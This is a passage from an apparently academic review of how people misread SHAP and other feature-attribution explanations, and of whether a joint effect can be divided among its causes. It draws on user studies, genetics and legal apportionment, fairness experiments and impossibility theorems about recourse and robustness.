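The 28.7% is barely above the 28% or so expected from random guessing, since the unanswerable questions about SHAP had three or four options each. Some of the errors may come from common sense, because most people would expect a better repayment record to raise a credit score, whatever the chart shows. But the interviews suggest that many people do get such answers from the bars.

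People also did better on the answerable questions, so the improvement doesn't come only from ticking "cannot tell" more often. But practice may have helped, because the instructions for the chatbot groups included sample questions much like those in the test, such as whether a better record of paying on time would raise the applicant's score.

Xuan and colleagues also found that 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation shown. Applicants would probably ask such questions less often, since the instructions told people to find out what the explanation could and couldn't tell them. The figure is also approximate because a language model sorted the questions. With SHAP charts, the most common question of this kind was about what to change.

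### Data scientists, engineers and job counsellors

On the misreading view, attributions are meant for experts, so the view would be stronger if experts read them correctly. The evidence on experts is also discouraging. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. They also cite Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of feature attributions didn't always match the assumptions behind the methods.

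Experts may do better when they can test their conclusions. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for finding errors in an image classifier. It ranked the classifier's internal components by their attributions and showed what each one responded to. In one task, the classifier misidentified a picture because text had been placed over it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted its predictions towards lower-status jobs.

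When they had only attributions, all eight participants looked for associations between components and predictions. They then received sliders for weakening or strengthening components. All eight used these to run at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis first. Seven tested whether a suspicious component was necessary for the error by switching it off. Only two strengthened a component that favoured the right answer.

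Participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before they had the sliders, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five pointed out limits to their causal conclusions without being asked. One, for instance, wondered whether changing one component also affected others.

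Labarta and colleagues caution that all eight participants used attributions first and sliders second, so practice may explain part of the shift. The errors were also easy to spot, and everyone corrected both. The attributions described components inside the model instead of its inputs, and they weren't SHAP values. Only one participant understood exactly how the sliders scaled a component, so people may not need to understand a tool fully to start testing causes with it. A bank could give a refused applicant a similar tool, such as a form that shows how the score changes as she edits her answers.

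People who make decisions with SHAP often can't run such tests. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, 2022) ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe. An algorithm rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for at least a year as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then stated their confidence in their choice on a five-point scale. In three of six job centres, they also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest.

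To estimate which features counsellors treated as important, Wan and colleagues identified seven features, such as age and receipt of a certain welfare payment, that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings. They then compared cases where SHAP's list included at least four of these features with cases where it included none. The gap in confidence between them was 0.28 points larger in the centres that showed SHAP. Seeing SHAP therefore made counsellors relatively more confident when its list matched what they already seemed to believe.

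The counsellors rated people after seeing the algorithm's rating, so the seven features may partly reflect the algorithm's priorities. But the result was similar for features that led counsellors to overrule the algorithm. With only three centres in each group, local differences could also have affected the result, although Wan and colleagues think this unlikely because the effect was larger when there was more overlap.

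They suggest that causal misreading is part of the problem. If SHAP shows that being over 56 raised someone's predicted risk, a counsellor may conclude that being over 56 makes it harder to find work. This may be true, but the attribution shows only how the algorithm used age. The experiment measured confidence and didn't ask counsellors what they thought the chart meant, so it supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it. It shows that plausible attributions can raise confidence in a prediction for a reason unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

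### Clinicians

Doctors mostly say they like SHAP. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists gave SHAP plots of a model's overall behaviour an average of 4.5 out of 5, against 4.2 for counterfactual statements and 3.1 for LIME. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model's prediction, and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

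Their reasons for liking it are less reassuring. Many of the heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* felt that the SHAP charts matched their clinical experience. One said they would also have expected a certain blood marker to matter most. The same kind of agreement made the job counsellors more confident. Another specialist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, though most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation. Some asked for the normal range of each measurement, which would give them a medical standard of comparison. SHAP instead compares a patient's prediction with the model's average prediction.

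A rating also doesn't measure how someone interprets a chart. One clinician in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* praised the SHAP plot for highlighting "the most important risk drivers". The clinician could have meant the features that drive the model's estimate or the causes of disease. The same study gave clinicians counterfactuals that were worded more causally, including one that reducing cholesterol by a certain amount would lower the patient's risk by 15%. The model supports only the claim that its prediction would fall.

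Few of these studies checked whether users understood the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, after an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. The paper acknowledges that the study didn't test whether they interpreted the explanations correctly. An earlier study of a tool for patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, concluded that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough unless someone explains the chart to them (*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*).

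Not all clinicians find explanations helpful. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation to a model's recommendation didn't significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding how the model had reached it. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views didn't change. All of these measures are self-reported.

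### What researchers conclude from SHAP

Researchers who publish SHAP results have more time than a doctor on a ward and presumably more training than a loan applicant, but many also read the charts as facts about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked through more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them. Of those 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Typical claims were that a feature has a positive impact on an outcome, or matters more to it than another feature does. One paper concluded that its SHAP values revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

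The 42% may include some that made only descriptive claims, because Ragodos and colleagues counted any claim about how an outcome varies with a feature in the data. But words such as "impact" and "drives" encourage a causal reading, and the study found that SHAP and LIME are unreliable even for descriptive claims. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, trained accurate models on it, and compared the attributions with the true weights. The attributions often differed from the weights, even on whether a feature's effect was positive or negative, and the mismatch grew with the number of features.

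For SHAP, the main reason is that an attribution depends on how far a feature's value is from its average. In the earlier example of a score that adds 5 points per year in a job, an applicant four years below the average got an attribution of −20, although every additional year raises the score. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the attribution by the distance from the average, which here gives −20 / −4 = 5, the correct weight. This improved the results in their tests but didn't remove the errors. They recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses about the data and using other methods to test them.

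Medical papers now often warn that attributions aren't causal, but the rest of the text doesn't always reflect the warning. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, which studies patients with bleeding in the brain, describes its method under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", then notes a few lines later that SHAP doesn't infer causality. The fertility study *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* warns more clearly that a high attribution for embryo quality or a woman's age doesn't mean that changing that factor would change the chance of a live birth. It then recommends using the attributions to counsel patients, although patients are unlikely to have read the warning.

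The risk is greatest when someone turns attributions into instructions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests that a language model could convert SHAP charts into short summaries of which features raise a patient's risk "and what adjustments follow". SHAP values can't supply those adjustments. They would have to come from the medical knowledge bases that the review also recommends as a source for the summaries.

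*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, gives an example of how an attribution could be misread. A high dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, may predict death because doctors give them to the sickest patients. A doctor who cut the dose to lower the predicted risk might harm the patient. The review found 64 studies that reported explanations, but few that showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

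### How far labels can repair the reading

A general warning that SHAP isn't causal leaves readers to work out which of their conclusions it rules out. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes supplying explanations with cards that let readers check whether their conclusions are justified for a given model. In its example, a doctor looks at a chart of SHAP values for age and draws conclusions that seem natural but hold only if the model behaves in certain ways. A card for the loan model could state that a higher income never lowers the score, but raises it only for people with a steady job. Applicant A could then see that a higher income alone wouldn't help.

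Xuan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much such labels could help, and it suggests the benefit would be modest. Participants who had a note about what the chart showed, and instructions to judge whether it contained enough information, still recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable questions. The rise to 49.7% followed about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot that responded to their questions, so a line of small print under a bank's chart would probably help less.

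Labels also make a chart less satisfying. People who learned about the SHAP chart's limits from a chatbot rated the chart as less detailed than people who saw it without the chatbot. Those whose chatbot also provided a suitable explanation didn't share this dissatisfaction, and they recognised more of the unanswerable questions. No group in the study received the extra explanation without hearing about the limits, but in the interviews, people who did often kept their original misreading, so people probably need both.

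Better labelling can therefore correct some false conclusions, and developers who know which baseline and value function they are using have good reasons to keep using attributions. But an applicant who reads the label "this chart doesn't show what you should change" will still want to know what she should change. A bank that wants her to read the chart correctly has to tell her that as well. Even with both kinds of help, people in the study missed about a third of the questions that couldn't be answered from the chart.

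## Whether a joint effect can be divided among its causes

Labels can warn people not to read a bar as advice, but a SHAP chart also relies on the assumption that the gap between a score and its baseline can be divided into one part per feature. This is easy to accept when a model adds up its inputs, but the loan model doesn't. In that model, a steady job adds 40 points for someone with a high income and nothing for anyone else. Biologists and philosophers argued about how to divide joint effects long before machine learning, often when debating how much of a person's height or intelligence comes from their genes.

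### Bricks, mortar and forces

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, Lewontin thinks it absurd to compare their contributions by the volume of bricks and mortar. He finds it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, or what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertilizer rather than water. He concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of a single event.

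Some joint effects can be divided among their causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because the two forces can be calculated separately, the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's law. If gravity pulls the particle with three units of force and electricity pulls it the same way with one, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. Each force has the same strength whether or not the other is present. In the loan model, by contrast, the number of points a steady job is worth depends on the applicant's income.

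Geneticists often use analysis of variance to answer a different question. It splits a person's difference from the population mean into a genetic part, an environmental part, a part for their interaction and an error term. SHAP also starts from the difference between a case and the mean, but it divides interactions among the features instead of reporting them separately. Lewontin objects to this change of question. The results of analysis of variance describe one population, and the same causes can give quite different results in another.

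The loan model shows what he means. When half the population has a high income and half has a steady job, the scores have a variance of 300, of which the analysis assigns 100 to income, 100 to the job and 100 to their interaction. If nine in ten people had a steady job, the figures would be 324, 36 and 36. Income's share would rise from a third to more than four fifths, although the bank's rule would be the same.

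Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation can increase the total. If everyone in the original population got a steady job, the variance of the scores would rise from 300 to 400, because income would then make a 40-point difference to everyone's score. So the 100 assigned to the job is not the amount by which the variance would fall if everyone had the same job status.

He prefers the full table of outcomes for every combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. In the fruit-fly data he plots, the survival of larvae depends on both their genes and the temperature, and many genetic types that survive better than others at one temperature survive worse at another. For the loan model, a table of four rows covers every combination. A model with 20 yes/no features would need more than a million rows, so people need a summary to understand it.

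Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to single out genes or environment as responsible in an individual case. A credit refusal is also an individual case, but a bank can at least run its model on any combination of inputs, whereas nobody can vary a person's genes and upbringing in this way.

### Who lost A's 40 points

Applicant A has neither a high income nor a steady job and scores 40. An approved applicant has both and scores 80. Suppose we replace the approved applicant's entries with A's, one at a time. If we replace income first, the score falls to 40, and replacing the job then changes nothing. If we replace the job first, the score also falls to 40, and replacing income then changes nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns −20 to each feature, although changing a single feature in any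 application moves the score by either 40 points or none.

Comparing A with one particular person avoids Lewontin's complaint about populations. With the mean as the baseline, A's two bars would grow from −5 to −9 each if nine in ten people had a steady job. With an approved applicant as the baseline, they stay at −20 whatever the population. But the comparison doesn't show which feature was responsible for the lost points.

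Applicant B has a steady job but a low income, and differs from the approved applicant only in income, so income accounts for all 40 points in either order. Lewontin's conclusion is therefore too broad for questions about a difference between two cases, because interacting causes make such a difference hard to divide only when more than one of them differs.

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes a concept from game theory that isolates the part in dispute. The economist John Harsanyi defined the dividend of a group as its payoff minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For two players who start from nothing, the dividend of the pair is

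d(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j)

Štrumbelj and Kononenko split this joint effect equally between the features. For A it is −40 + 40 + 40 = +40, so each feature receives +20, which changes its −40 to −20.

Other divisions of the dividend also produce complete attributions. If the entire +40 went to income, income's attribution would be 0 and the job's would be −40. The model's behaviour determines the size of the dividend but not how to divide it, and the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom.

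### A product of features

Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that multiplies its d inputs together:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

The inputs are independent and each has a mean of zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, because the unknown input contributes its mean to the product. Only the last input to become known changes the expected output, and each input is equally likely to be last, so every input gets an attribution of f(x)/d whatever its value. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each attribution is about 6.7.

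Kumar and colleagues find equal shares uninformative, since one input may be far larger than the others. But the three inputs do matter equally by two measures, since setting any of them to zero would remove the whole output and doubling any of them would double it. They differ if we instead add 1 to one input at a time, which raises the output to 40 for the smallest input and to 22 for the largest.

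A bigger problem is that a very different model could produce the same chart. Three features that each add 6.7 points would also get equal bars, but removing one would lower the output by 6.7 points instead of 20. Someone who sees only the bars can't tell whether each feature adds points separately or only when all three are present.

### Whether additivity belongs in an explanation

The Shapley value is unique only if we accept the additivity axiom, under which a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. Kumar and colleagues object that adding two games together usually has no clear meaning. They also quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

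The additivity axiom seems natural for some models. Many tree-based models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and under additivity a feature's attribution for the whole model is the sum of its attributions for the trees. The axiom seems less natural when a bank multiplies two scores or approves only applicants who pass two tests.

To show what could happen without additivity, Kumar and colleagues consider a rule that gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the others. The rule satisfies the remaining axioms, but if a model added −20 for one feature and −2 for another, the rule would assign −11 to each. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for saying anything useful about additive models, but they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about non-additive ones. That is true of the product but not of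 the loan model, where B's chart correctly distinguishes a low income from a steady job.

The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming additivity. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, prefer a proof by the economist Peyton Young that uses completeness, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity, which matches Lundberg and Lee's consistency, requires that a player's share not fall unless at least one of that player's marginal contributions falls. A player's share therefore depends only on that player's marginal contributions.

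The equal-division rule breaks this condition. If the feature that added −2 added −10 instead, the other feature's attribution would move from −11 to −15, even though its own effect on the score was still −20. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer Shapley values, whatever they think of adding games together. But the argument works only if the effect should be divided into shares that sum to the whole.

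### Dividing damages among wrongdoers

Courts have to divide joint effects. When several people harm a victim, the victim is entitled to the full damages and no more, so the wrongdoers' payments must add up to that amount. Ferey and Dehez treat the wrongdoers as players in a game in which each group's payoff is the damage it would have caused without the others.

Their main example is an English case, Webb v Barclays Bank. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak after childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank where she worked. A hospital later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The damages came to £165,953, of which the court attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank's negligence had put her in the doctors' hands, so the court made it responsible for a quarter of the amputation damages and the hospital trust for the rest:

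| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Shapley shares | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |

The court's division is a weighted Shapley value, which splits a joint effect by unequal weights instead of equally. Ferey and Dehez find the same two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American guide to the law. A court first separates the damage by causation as far as it can. It then divides each indivisible part according to the parties' responsibility. The weights of 25% and 75% therefore reflect a judgment about both what caused the harm and whose conduct was worse.

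Ferey and Dehez set two limits on an acceptable division. Each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone, and at most the damage their participation added. If two people's acts were both necessary for the harm, neither would have caused any of it alone, and either could have prevented all of it by not acting. The limits then allow any division, including one in which one person pays everything.

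No division of A's loss can satisfy both of these limits. Each shortcoming alone would have caused a loss of 40 points, so each should be assigned at least 40. But neither added to the loss that the other would have caused, so each should be assigned at most zero. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that their findings would be different where causes overlap in this way, and they apply the Shapley value to such cases in a separate paper, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. The Shapley value still splits A's loss equally, but that split no longer lies within limits that both sides could accept.

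Courts have faced similar problems. In Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's exposed wires as he fell towards the rocks, and was electrocuted. According to Ferey and Dehez, the court drastically reduced what the company had to pay because the fall would have injured him badly anyway. If a bank reasoned this way about each of A's shortcomings in turn, it would blame neither.

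Ferey and Dehez also mention that, to give people the right incentive to take care, it may be best to charge each wrongdoer for all the harm they could have prevented, even if the payments then add up to more than the damage. In Mrs Webb's case, the bank would pay £165,953 and the trust £112,008, which together far exceed her loss. They consider this unfair and prefer shares that sum to the damage.

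Liability law therefore gives good support for using the Shapley value to divide damages. It gives less support for using the value in explanations, because A's 40 points are not a sum of money that someone has to pay. The bank can tell A that either shortcoming alone was enough for a refusal, without dividing the points between them.

### Scoring groups of features

A method can instead report joint effects without dividing them. Interaction indices, of which Harsanyi's dividends are a simple version, assign numbers to pairs and larger groups of features as well as to single ones. Compared with an approved applicant, A would see −40 for income, −40 for the job and +40 for the overlap. This is harder to read than two equal bars, but it shows that the two losses are the same 40 points. But the list soon gets long, because 20 features form 190 pairs, in addition to any larger groups.

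Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score whole groups and deliberately give up additivity. Their method, ICECREAM, measures how much closer an outcome comes to being certain when a group C of features is set to its actual values:

score(C) = 1 − log P(outcome | do(C)) / log P(outcome)

The score is 1 if those values guarantee the outcome, 0 if they leave its probability unchanged, and negative if they make it less likely. Applied to the loan model, where three quarters of applicants are refused, it gives these results:

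| | Income alone | Job alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B's refusal | 1 | −1.4 | 1 |
| An approval | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores in A's row would be impossible if they had to add up. Oesterle and colleagues argue that when one feature fully explains an outcome, adding another shouldn't raise the score. Their scores also depend on how common each value is. If an outcome needs two events, with probabilities of 10% and 80%, the rarer event scores 0.9 and the more common one 0.1. This fits the experiments in which people gave more credit to unusual causes.

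ICECREAM searches groups of features in order of size and returns the smallest ones that explain the outcome well enough. For A it would return low income and the lack of a steady job as two separate explanations. In a credit example, Oesterle and colleagues note that SHAP can rank a loan's purpose and the applicant's housing and personal status as the top three features without showing whether those three together are enough to produce the prediction. ICECREAM's search can be slow, because 20 features can form more than a million groups. In practice, Oesterle and colleagues accept scores slightly below 1, so a small group may leave part of the outcome unexplained.

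### How people divide rewards

Even if shares are partly a convention, people might find the Shapley convention natural. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake in the result to divide money among three others. In one version, three musicians could earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None could perform alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200.

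People typically chose a division between the Shapley value and an equal split. When recipients earned their positions in a quiz, the average choices fitted a mixture of the two with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value. The weight was similar when recipients got their positions at random. It was about 1.5 times as large in the musicians' story, which implies fees of roughly $355, $300 and $245. The averages were consistent with symmetry and additivity, but people clearly broke the dummy axiom by giving money to recipients who added nothing to any group.

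d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found less support for the Shapley value when players could also earn something alone. They asked 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another to divide 60 pieces of gold among three players of a video game. In one game, Alice could earn 10 alone while Bob and Charlie could earn nothing, but Bob was more useful in a team. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 25 each and Charlie 10. Most participants' divisions lay between an equal split and giving everything to Alice.

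Participants also violated additivity. Some games differed only in that every player could earn 5 more pieces by playing alone. This shouldn't have affected the division, since the three were playing together and the change was the same for all of them. Yet participants gave the same division in only 58% of these comparisons, and most of those cases came from people who always split the gold equally. Only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a player who never added anything.

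In *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, Nizri, Azaria and Hazon try to make the results more acceptable by breaking a game into simpler ones that are easy to explain. Someone could explain A's chart the same way, as 40 points off for income, 40 off for the job, and 40 added back, split equally between the two, because the same points can't be lost twice. Their method assumes that people who find each small division fair should accept the total. The additivity results from d'Eon and Larson give some reason to doubt that.

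All of these experiments concern rewards for people, and generosity probably explains much of the money that went to players who contributed nothing. People have no such reason to give credit to a model input like income. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that video game players usually share their loot equally, and the researchers suggest that people might divide losses differently. So the experiments show that the Shapley axioms don't simply describe ordinary fairness, but they provide little evidence of how an applicant would divide the blame for a refusal.

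### Shares and strengths

Dividing an outcome fairly among its causes is different from measuring how strong each cause was. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes the Shapley value as a formula for sharing profits and contrasts it with the degree of responsibility, which measures a cause's strength by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it. The same ambiguity arises in law, where Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several meanings of the claim that one cause of a harm was more important than another.

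The two measures rank the loan cases differently. In this table, the refused applicants' points are relative to an approved applicant, and the approved applicant's are relative to someone with neither a high income nor a steady job:

| | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility | Effect of changing income alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant's high income | 20 points | 1 | 40 points |
| A's low income | 20 points | 1/2 | 0 points |
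| B's low income | 40 points | 1 | 40 points |

The approved applicant's high income and A's low income have equally long bars, but the approval depended on the high income, while A would have been refused even with a high income. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the approved applicant's income and job can each get 1 for the approval, which needed both.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiment with teams counting triangles is the closest evidence on which of these measures people use to judge responsibility. The degree of responsibility matched participants' judgments better than the alternatives tested, but the Shapley value wasn't among them, so the result doesn't show that people would reject Shapley shares. The experiment does suggest that people can hold two people fully responsible for the same result, which a chart can't express if its bars must sum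 to the total.

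## Whether an attribution tells what would change the outcome

An attribution chart can divide a score among the inputs without showing what would raise it. Woodward holds that an explanation should let someone work out how the outcome would have differed if an input had been different. A refused applicant also has a practical reason to want this, since she may be able to change some of her inputs.

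Kumar and colleagues show that an attribution can fail this test even when a model has only one feature. Their model is

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x follows a standard normal distribution, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The mean output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the attribution to x is +2. She knows that her x is above average and that it counted in her favour, so she might expect a higher x to raise her output further. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, and any change to x lowers it.

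This example has only one feature, so there is no joint effect to divide, and every complete method with this baseline gives that feature the whole difference between 2 and 0, which is +2. She can learn from the attribution that replacing her x with a random value from the population would lower the output by 2 on average, but not that raising x to 1.5 would lower the output to 1.75. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the average, as Ragodos and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here because the result is still +2.

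### Two models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They ask whether a user who sees only the attributions can tell how a model responds to a small change in a feature from its current value. They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that higher savings would raise a score or would lower it. The user can apply any rule to the attributions, including a randomized one.

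Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. With guessing, the two always add up to 1, so a useful rule needs a higher total.

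The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with a marginal value function satisfy both conditions. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- In some baseline cases, the feature lies outside the small range that the user is asking about. One training example is enough.
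- The possible models include ones that behave as either hypothesis says inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately large neural networks of a common type, called ReLU networks, meet this condition because they are built from straight-line pieces.

The proof constructs two models with equal attributions and opposite behaviour near the applicant. Suppose a score depends only on savings, which are spread evenly between £0 and £10,000 in the population, and an applicant has £5,000. The bank uses one of these two models, which follow straight lines between the points shown:

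| Savings | £0 | £4,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model 1 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 |
| Score in model 2 | 25 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 25 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 50 and the population an average of 40, so both attribute +10 to savings. If the bank approves scores of 60 or more, she needs £1,000 more in savings under model 1 and £1,000 less under model 2.

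Changing the slopes of the lines outside the range from £4,000 to £6,000 can give the mean any value, and completeness then determines the attribution. If model 1 gave a score of 50 at both ends instead of 25, the mean would rise to 50 and the attribution would fall to zero, but the scores of applicants with savings near £5,000 would stay the same.

Any rule that looks only at the attribution has to treat the two models alike. If it rejects the first hypothesis with probability h, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h. Therefore

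specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues state the main theorem for one feature and extend it to groups of features in an appendix. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP values, but that would need a different proof.

They also show that a simpler method, the gradient, can succeed where SHAP and integrated gradients fail. The gradient always reveals whether a sufficiently small change would affect the output, because it doesn't depend on inputs far from the one being explained. For the same reason, it may not help predict the effect of a larger change.

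### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore average over a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compute the attribution at x = 1, using a baseline in which x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

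In their proof, the output rises with x when a is greater than 1/n, but the attribution is positive only when a is greater than some number above 2. For any a in between, the attribution is negative even though raising x would raise the output. This happens in at least 28% of cases.

They then tested real networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. To see how a network actually behaved, they ran it on 20 copies of a test case in which one feature was moved up or down by as much as a tenth of its range.

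One task, recourse, was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output. The other was to spot spurious features, which in this test meant deciding whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

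The recourse test probably makes SHAP look worse than it needs to. It treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, which fails even for additive models when a value is below average, as in the job-tenure example. Someone who knew the average could correct for this, but the test included no such correction. This may also be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum instead of its mean, since no applicant can be below the minimum. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it allows rules that use the applicant's values and the baseline.

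### What else the reader has to know

If a user knows that a model is linear, the theorem no longer applies. The user can divide a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline to get its weight, then use the weight to calculate the effect of any change to that feature. How much a user can learn from an attribution therefore depends on what they already know about the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the original prediction had left open. SHAP fails to meet even this low standard when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the mean output and on cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. A deep enough tree can give any predictions for a finite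 list of other applicants without changing its predictions for those cases. Seeing SHAP values for any finite number of additional applicants doesn't help.

SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients do if the reader knows that they can't change too quickly from one case to the next. The result for trees may not help much in practice, though, because the proof uses samples of more than 2ᴷ cases for a tree with at most K successive splits. A credit model that adds up 300 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree with as many as 1,800 successive splits, for which the proof would use more than 2¹⁸⁰⁰ cases.

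Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a good explanation. They still consider attributions useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For decisions about people, they recommend giving facts about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. They find similar limits for counterfactual explanations unless the method is certain to find the closest counterfactual.

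*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method, even one designed for recourse, can both always point to a helpful change and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. Suppose a bank approves applicants with savings below £4,000 or above £6,000. Someone with £4,100 should be told that her savings are too high, and someone with £5,900 that they are too low. A robust attribution would change gradually between these two cases, so it would pass through zero somewhere. An applicant at that point would get no advice, although she could be approved by either saving more or saving less.

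Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return several attributions, so that this applicant could hear about both options. Others have tried to make a single attribution more local. *VARSHAP* (2025) argues that SHAP has difficulty with local behaviour because it depends on the whole dataset, and proposes a local attribution based on variance. Removing that dependence would fix the problem in the savings example, where the lines far from the applicant determined her attribution, but it would not resolve the conflict Fokkema and colleagues describe.

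### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. To check whether a feature matters within a certain range, they sample random values from the range and see whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect there. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a range of width δ, using n runs, is

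1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L at 1, a change of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting one feature's effect. But when ten features can move together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A bank could run most credit models 20,000 times, but it couldn't search every combination of 40 features this way.

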